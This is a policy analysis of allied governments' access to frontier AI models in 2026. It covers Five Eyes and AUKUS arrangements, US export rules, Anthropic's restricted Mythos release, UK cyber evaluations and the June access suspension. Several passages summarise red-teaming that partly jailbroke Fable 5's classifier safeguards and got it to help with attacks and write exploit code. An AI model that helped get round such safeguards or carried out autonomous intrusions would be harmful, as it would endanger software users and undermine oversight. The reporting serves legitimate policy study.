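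The NSA has no guaranteed access either. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026. Defense One explains that the executive order behind this effort sets up a voluntary arrangement, under which developers can give the US government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute in June 2026. Allies can therefore hardly rely on the NSA for guaranteed access. The US government can put pressure on American companies in ways that Australia and Canada cannot, but it has not promised to do so on their behalf.

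The five countries' interior and security ministers met in Sydney that month and committed to working with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They named no model, developer or deadline, and did not define "timely". They also compared lessons from their national AI exercises and discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny. A shared view of those characteristics could matter later if Washington restricts models on grounds that its allies have helped to define.

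The published texts may understate what the agencies do together, because most agreements between intelligence services are secret. The public cannot tell whether a British officer posted to the NSA may use its models, or how many of the flaws those models find are shared with the other four countries. A paper by Social Cyber reports that Washington imposed the June controls without consulting its Five Eyes and NATO allies, but the allies' correspondence would be better evidence. On 24 June a member of the public asked New Zealand's signals intelligence agency for any such correspondence and for any earlier assessment of the risk of losing access to an American model. The agency extended its deadline to 21 August, saying it needed to consult. The public record of the request shows no decision (Marcus 2026, *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*).

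### AUKUS: sharing models that governments developed

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further through AUKUS, the defence partnership they announced in September 2021. Pillar I is to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other military technology, including AI and autonomy, advanced cyber, electronic warfare and undersea warfare, according to the Australian Department of Defence.

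At the first AI trial, at Upavon in England on 28 April 2023, the three countries flew jointly developed AI on surveillance drones. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that they ran models on one another's aircraft and retrained the models in flight. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, says a later trial in Australia tested robotic vehicles and their sensors for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

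At Project Convergence, an American-led exercise in 2024, the partners linked several algorithms in sequence to detect targets and support decisions, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). A human "AI officer" had to review the result before an Australian drone could be used for a strike. Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official quoted by Fox News, said that each country used to train models on its own data for its own equipment, but that the three could now combine any of their datasets, models and platforms.

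In a July 2025 exercise, a crewed Australian P-8A patrol plane ran algorithms that the three countries had developed together to analyse signals from their sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms let the forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. In March 2026 the partners tested drones on Salisbury Plain in England, with a shared command hub that passed sensor data between them almost instantly.

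Here the allies shared models as well as findings, but the official accounts mention no commercial frontier model. The partners developed the shared models together for narrow tasks, such as recognising a submarine by its sound. They could therefore agree among themselves who might copy the models, which they cannot do with a model that belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI.

Pillar II has also moved slowly. Ministers announced its first "signature project" on 30 May 2026. It will develop equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). Mondaq reports that John Healey, then British defence secretary, conceded at the meeting that "we talked too much and delivered too little". The United States Studies Centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, considers commercial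 technology companies critical to Pillar II but finds that poor financial incentives and difficult procurement have long deterred them from defence work. Leading AI developers have since signed contracts with the Pentagon, so these obstacles may now deter them less, at least in the United States, the largest market.

### The easing of American export rules in 2024

American law controls sensitive exports through two main sets of rules. The State Department licenses exports of listed military goods and services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations.

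The US Commerce and State Departments both relaxed their export rules for AUKUS in 2024. In April the Commerce Department removed licence requirements and widened exceptions for exports to Australia and Britain, according to a summary reproduced by Visual Compliance (2024). On 15 August the State Department certified that the two countries had export controls comparable to America's, and Britain introduced a reciprocal licence the next day, according to the law firm Sidley (2024). The State Department then exempted most ITAR-controlled exports to the two countries from licensing, according to *Major Export Controls Revisions and the AUKUS Trilateral Security Partnership* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2024).

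The exemption applies only if both sender and recipient are approved users and the item is not on an Excluded Technology List, as Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* explains. Canada received only a faster licensing process from this rule, according to the US Department of State (2024). The department later made the exemption final, with changes, and in May 2026 the three defence ministers supported shortening the Excluded Technology List.

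These changes do little to help allies obtain a commercial model served over the internet. A general-purpose model is not ordinarily a military item, so the ITAR exemption does not apply to it, although a version trained to guide a weapon might be one. The Commerce Department's rule covers civilian technology, but using a hosted model generally needed no licence anyway. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, the department had reasoned that a company selling computing capacity over the internet provides a service and does not export software to its customers. Both changes only remove a legal obstacle for an American exporter who wants to sell, and give a British or Australian agency no claim against an exporter who refuses.

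The easing offered little protection against the June directive. In a letter quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the suspension included cyber defenders from partner countries.

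In practice, the department was now treating the use of a hosted model as something export law could control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might have to block API requests, and that letting a foreign employee use the model could count as a "deemed export" even inside the United States. It is unclear whether an Australian agency could have relied on the 2024 rule, but this made no practical difference at the time because Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

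### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly had a general rule on its allies' access to advanced AI. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided the world into three groups and controlled exports of both advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The threshold for weights was 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure California later used to define a frontier model.

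| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of closed models above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close partners | All of the Five Eyes, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | No national cap | No licence for recipients located and headquartered in the group |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | National cap equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with ways to obtain more | Licence required, with refusal the usual answer |
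| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | Licence required, with refusal the usual answer | Licence required, with refusal the usual answer |

The ranking did not closely follow America's alliances. Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was among the close partners, while 19 members of NATO, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group. Poland therefore faced a cap on the chips it could import, even though its officers could plan joint operations with American forces.

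The rule did not cover open-weight models, and it controlled the transfer of weights, not the use of a model from abroad. An American developer would have needed a licence to copy its weights to a Polish company's servers in Warsaw, but a customer in Warsaw could still have sent requests to a server in Virginia. The exemption for close partners allowed a developer to send its weights to a British company, for example, without first asking the US government for permission, but did not require any developer to do so.

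On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group. The decision was good news for Poland and India. Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan had less to gain because they lost a written exemption for model weights that they had hardly had time to use.

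### "Australian eyes only" and an American model

An ally that obtains a model must still decide which secrets the model may process. Governments mark secret documents to show who may read them. Australia uses the marking AUSTEO, "Australian Eyes Only", for material that only Australian personnel may see, which excludes even its Five Eyes partners.

Suppose an Australian naval analyst wants a model to compare a hundred AUSTEO reports on a foreign submarine. If she sends them to an American company's ordinary service, the text leaves Australian control, which the marking forbids. If the developer agrees to install the model on a secure Australian network with no outside connection, only Australians see the reports, as the marking requires. But the marking gives Australia no right to keep the model after the licence ends, to have faults repaired or to receive the next version.

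The problem is harder if the navy fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the reports to recognise submarines better. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that the original files remain easy to classify, but the status of the improved model is uncertain. Its new skill comes partly from Australian secrets and partly from weights that an American company trained.

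Australia could mark the new weights AUSTEO too, which would be the cautious choice because models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. But the developer's American engineers could then no longer inspect the model when it failed, and Australia could not put it on an allied aircraft the way AUKUS partners share their submarine-detection algorithms. Without the marking, Australia could share the model more easily but might reveal what it knows about the submarine. The marking determines only who may handle the new weights. The contract and American law determine who may supply, update or withdraw the underlying model.

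The Lowy Institute compares this with the F-35 fighter. Australia and Britain own their aircraft but need regular software and data updates to use them fully, and they set up a laboratory in the United States to produce some of that data. But an F-35 stays in service for decades, while Anthropic may retire a model within months. Australia would keep its reports and could fine-tune the successor on them, but it would have to pay for the training and testing again and would still need permission to install the new model.

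The June directive granted or denied access to the model by nationality, rather like a secrecy marking. Under its terms, an Australian officer cleared to read American intelligence could not use Mythos 5 to analyse it.

### When armed forces rely on a foreign model

Losing access to a model during a military operation could lead to deaths. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) compares this danger with a 2022 incident in which explosive Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their Starlink satellite connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, had decided not to activate the service in that area. The US government can also restrict a service through the company that runs it. After war with Iran began in February 2026, the American company Planet Labs stopped releasing most satellite images of the region at the White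 House's request. Customers of AI companies are in much the same position as customers of these satellite services.

A supplier could also quietly downgrade a model, as Leicht feared. Gupta calls this a "soft kill switch" and warns that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a precision strike. That example is not very convincing, because a large model running on a distant server often takes longer than that to answer, so it would be a poor choice for the task. A slow decline in the quality of intelligence analysis is more plausible. An army could look for it by giving the model the same test questions every day, although small changes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

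Armed forces also inherit the developer's decisions about what a model should refuse to do. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. An allied army that disagreed with these limits would have less influence over the company than the Pentagon, which did not get them lifted. Gupta compares this to India's French-made Rafale fighters: France withheld the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French approval for any substantial modification, including fitting its own weapons.

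Running the model domestically reduces some of these risks but may leave others. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. Encryption protects stored files if only the customer holds the key, but a model normally has to process text in readable form, so whoever runs the machines may be able to see it. Data centres can also be attacked. During the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served many clients.

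Outsiders cannot easily judge how far allied forces already depend on frontier models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put frontier AI on its classified networks. It is not publicly known whether allied officers working alongside American forces may use those systems, or what an allied headquarters would do if the systems became unavailable during an operation.

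Gupta proposes that military contracts forbid suppliers to withdraw a service during a conflict and require them to disclose significant changes to a model. The disclosure requirement is realistic and would help an army that needs to retest a model before relying on it. The ban on withdrawal could stop a company from cutting off a customer for commercial reasons or because its chief executive disliked an operation. But like the voluntary memoranda, it would not protect the customer from an order by the US government.

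## April to early June 2026: Claude Mythos Preview is released only to chosen organisations

Until the spring of 2026, a government without early access to a frontier model could usually buy it a few weeks later. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to sell to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Only organisations that Anthropic chose could use it, and most of them were American.

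### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic had spent several weeks using the model to look for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many applications use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance.

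The same skill can help a developer repair a program or a criminal break into it. To sell the model safely, Anthropic needed safeguards that would stop attackers without stopping defenders, and it did not have them. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first and meanwhile give selected defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so the head start would be short.

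ORF Middle East, a research institute, called the restricted release partly a marketing tactic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw.

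Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Organisations with access reported far more flaws that spring, but they were also spending far more on the search. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. A state without access could therefore still do a good deal of the searching with models on public sale. But it would have more trouble telling which flaws an attacker could use, something Mythos could often demonstrate by writing a working exploit.

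### Who joined Project Glasswing, and what they found

Anthropic called its defensive access programme Project Glasswing. It named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that it did not name. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

The company chose members mainly for the software they maintained. This was a sensible way to protect many people quickly, since a repair to Linux or Windows benefits every country that runs it. But most companies that own such widely used software are American. The approach also did not directly protect code that only one country uses, such as its tax office's software, or the systems that Japanese banks run on their own premises.

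Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

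Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Security specialists had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

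These figures make the value of access harder to judge. A cyber agency that received the model would soon have found more flaws than it could repair, so a few weeks' delay in getting access might have done less harm than ministers feared. But until a flaw is repaired, another model can find it too. States outside the programme had to wait for repairs to shared software and could not check their own systems with the model in the meantime.

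### The British evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, then published the results in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test the institute used.

In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's exercises have four levels, from tasks for people without technical training to expert tasks. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs.

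Each exercise tests a single skill, whereas an intruder in a real company has to carry out many steps in sequence across several machines. The institute therefore also builds simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first looking around to gaining full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

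A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete this range, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the institute warned that the result did not necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Anthropic then gave the AI Security Institute a newer version, and the results improved within weeks. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, also covers GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

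| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Epoch AI explains that Glasswing members had received the stronger version on 7 April. The first public government evaluation therefore understated the capabilities of the model those companies were already using. The institute had a similar problem with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

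The ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. They had no staff or software defending them, the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests may also have understated the danger, because the institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the model was still making progress at that limit.

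The institute also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the institute needed harder tests to measure it.

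### Britain inside, Australia and Canada waiting

The evaluation gave British ministers information from their own staff. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that new models could do work that previously required rare expertise. Later that month Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

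As far as the public record shows, Britain's access was mainly for testing. Anthropic's head for the region said in mid-April that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). But at the start of June, the Financial Times still knew of no organisation outside the United States that had the model, except the UK institute. Either the plan was delayed or the banks did not disclose their access.

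Even parts of the American government had to wait for access. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April, and the US centre was reportedly testing it, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Australia signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, six days before the announcement. Capital Brief reported that during the same visit, the company's staff warned operators of the country's critical infrastructure about AI-powered attacks but did not mention the model they were about to unveil. Libatique reports in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* that Anthropic also briefed the Reserve Bank, the Treasury and 170 representatives of organisations that the government considers nationally significant, such as banks, grocery chains and health services. These briefings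 took place before the June expansion, when none of the recipients could use the model.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that also leads the country's cyber defence, had to rely largely on what others published. Its advice of 30 April drew on results from the UK institute and Mozilla (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It told Australian organisations that the model often stalled in more complex networks and needed human guidance, and took this as a sign that existing defences still worked. The UK institute's April post had been more cautious about the test range the model failed to complete, and in May a newer version completed it. The general advice to install updates and restrict access was still sound. But because the Australian agency relied on an ally's published tests, it could not rerun them or see that a stronger version was already in use.

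The directorate also pointed out that researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's methods of finding flaws. It advised organisations not to assume that attackers would stay many months behind the frontier.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic in April and publicly supported the restricted release, although Canadian agencies did not yet have access to the model. Global News quoted him calling the restricted release "the responsible path" because it gave people protecting critical systems a head start.

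### Germany and the European Union

Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic within days of the announcement. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said her staff had learned something from the developers about how the model worked but had not been able to test it, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). She thought the model raised questions of "national and European security and sovereignty".

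Of eight European cyber agencies that Politico asked, only Germany's BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise's *Anthropic*. A spokesperson for the Dutch agency, quoted by Gizmodo, said the impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details.

Financial regulators were worried too, because banks in one country depend on banks in others. On 21 April the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, called for all institutions to have access, to prevent misuse and keep competition fair, according to Reuters' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His first reason is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for restricting access, since each new user adds another way the model might leak. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Raconteur.

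The EU has the most extensive AI law of any middle power, but it could not use that law to get the model. As heise explains, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act cover only products on the EU market, and Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview there. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier still said that once the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed" access, IAPP reported. This threat was weak while Anthropic kept the model off the European market, but stronger for later models that the company hoped to sell there.

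The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by mid-May without result, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice.

### OpenAI's more open approach

On 11 May, OpenAI announced that it would give European companies, governments, cyber authorities and EU institutions, including the AI Office, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, PYMNTS reported. This was a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, in a limited preview for teams that OpenAI had vetted. Anthropic had not offered the Europeans similar access to Mythos Preview.

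OpenAI sold the ordinary GPT-5.5 to the public with automated safeguards against dangerous requests, and relaxed its restrictions for defenders who passed its checks. Anthropic let only the organisations on its list use Mythos. OpenAI's method gave many more defenders access, but it relied on safeguards that Anthropic did not think any company had made strong enough for a model like Mythos.

By the first comparisons, the European institutions got a model not much weaker than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the UK institute's expert exercises, according to Raconteur, compared with 73% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos did clearly better than GPT-5.5 on the ranges, and Epoch AI found a large gap between the two models at writing exploits. GPT-5.5-Cyber may have been nearly as useful as Mythos for an agency that mostly wants to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

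The Commission welcomed the offer and asked Anthropic for something similar, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). By early June, Chatham House listed the Commission among those OpenAI had decided to give access to, though it is not clear whether, or how much, European officials had used the model. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs should not be the "sole arbiters of cyber safety". But the Commission had no legal claim to either GPT-5.5-Cyber or Mythos.

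### Washington's part in the decision

The US government helped Anthropic decide which foreigners could use Mythos. In April the company told Information Age that it was working with American officials to decide when, how widely and in what form other countries would get the model.

At the end of the month, the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that an administration official cited computing capacity and security. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The security concern was easier to understand, because Information Age reported that Anthropic was already investigating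 whether a small group of outsiders had gained access to the model through one of its contractors.

Japan made its request directly to the US government. On 12 May, the country's three largest banks met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo and learned that Washington would look favourably on their request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Bessent told the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan's government and companies would get access within two weeks, which she disclosed ten days later, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026).

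Japan's access to Mythos Preview took three weeks. On 2 June, finance minister Satsuki Katayama confirmed that the government and some financial institutions now had it, as agreed with the US Treasury (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). Japan already had access to GPT-5.5. She supposed that the Americans had found it difficult to coordinate over classified information and defence, and over an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes. She said that the Japanese government had paid nothing and that the banks' contracts with Anthropic were private.

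Japan's AI Safety Institute had signed an agreement with Anthropic the previous October, but Katayama credited the commitment between the two finance ministries. The US Treasury had its own interest in helping, because a successful attack on a large Japanese bank could quickly spread to American ones.

### The expansion of 2 June

On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, more than twice as many as the White House had objected to five weeks earlier. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of the new members' code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. President Trump also signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models that day.

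Anthropic did not publish a list of countries. Citing a person familiar with the matter, the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names fourteen: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. The new members included Samsung, the payments network Swift and, according to people familiar with the matter, NATO and ENISA.

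Admission meant different things in different places:

- In Australia, the Signals Directorate welcomed the inclusion of the government and of private companies, five weeks after it had published advice based on other people's tests.
- In Canada, the government got access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, as Solomon confirmed to Global News.
- In Japan, Katayama understood that access had been granted but did not know when the work would begin. The government would not disclose whether companies outside finance, such as power and water suppliers, had access too, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).
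- In Germany, the public reports did not establish whether the BSI was among the new members.
- ENISA had an offer but was still negotiating the conditions. One open question was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems while ENISA used the model, as Dubois and Murgia (2026), in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, reported.

ENISA's question applies to every government that uses a hosted model for defence. The supplier may be able to see the list of unrepaired flaws the model has found, and a foreign intelligence service would want that list.

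### How a private company ranked states

Anthropic first gave access to the companies whose software most of the world uses, so the United States came first almost automatically. Britain was the exception, probably because it had a team that could test the model and give Anthropic useful findings. Anthropic never published a ranking of countries, and in April it may not have had one in mind.

The June list is harder to explain by software alone. New Zealand has about five million people, so an attack on its government's systems would affect far fewer than the 100 million people Anthropic gave as typical. Its membership of the Five Eyes is a more likely reason for its inclusion. Anthropic had said that "allied democracies" needed these tools, and most of the countries on the reported list are American allies. India and Switzerland are not, but India has a very large population and Switzerland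 has an important financial sector.

Neither a large market nor an investment in Anthropic guaranteed access. The EU waited almost two months for an offer of access. Singapore, whose sovereign wealth fund had led an investment round in Anthropic in February, was not among the fourteen countries named. According to ORF Middle East, a Singaporean minister told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would always get early access to frontier models.

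It is still unclear how much of this order Anthropic decided and how much Washington did. ORF Middle East wrote that the White House had turned the distribution list into a government decision within a month, and the Japanese case supports this. But the only public evidence of a refusal is the reported objection in April, and Anthropic later admitted more organisations than it had first proposed. The company may have persuaded officials, changed the list to suit them, or both. Who had decided mattered a great deal to the governments on the list when Washington changed its mind ten days later.

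## June 2026: Washington cuts off foreign access for 18 days

On 2 June, the day Anthropic widened Project Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to show the US government their strongest models early. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, using a power the executive order does not mention.

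### The executive order of 2 June

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design secret tests of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The review period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House.

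The order does not authorise a compulsory licence or mention allied governments. It singles out American users for help with access: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. An Australian agency hoping to become a trusted partner could not look up the classified threshold and had no published criteria to meet. RUSI contrasts this with EU law, which also lets a government body demand access to general-purpose models, but on a published legal basis.

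A voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

### One model with two sets of safeguards

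Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who tricked them slightly would probably get only something harmless. The worst case would be a "universal" jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's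 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote on X that the team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". Within a few hours, he and a colleague had got the model to give harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack using software tools, The Stack reported.

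Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found another method. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. One official said the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

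### From the letter to the return of service

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company switched off both models for everyone that evening but kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

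Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick issued a second letter dropping the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

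| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | On public sale | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | Switched off for all customers | Switched off for all customers |
| 26–30 June | Still switched off | More than 100 approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide | Approved US organisations; Anthropic still negotiating with Washington over foreign partners |

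The controls lasted 18 days, but allied cyber defenders waited longer for the version of the model made for them. SC Magazine UK reported that Fable 5 came back with a check on users' nationality, but Anthropic did not mention one when it announced the relaunch.

### How using a model became an export

An export control requires a person or company to get the government's permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Under American law, sharing such knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled blueprint to an Australian colleague on a temporary work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Australia. The rule does not apply if the colleague has become a US citizen or permanent resident.

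The Commerce Department normally lists the items it controls, but its list had no category for AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have created one for model weights, but the administration rescinded the rule in 2025. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

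Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually named particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services.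 But the firm knows of no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

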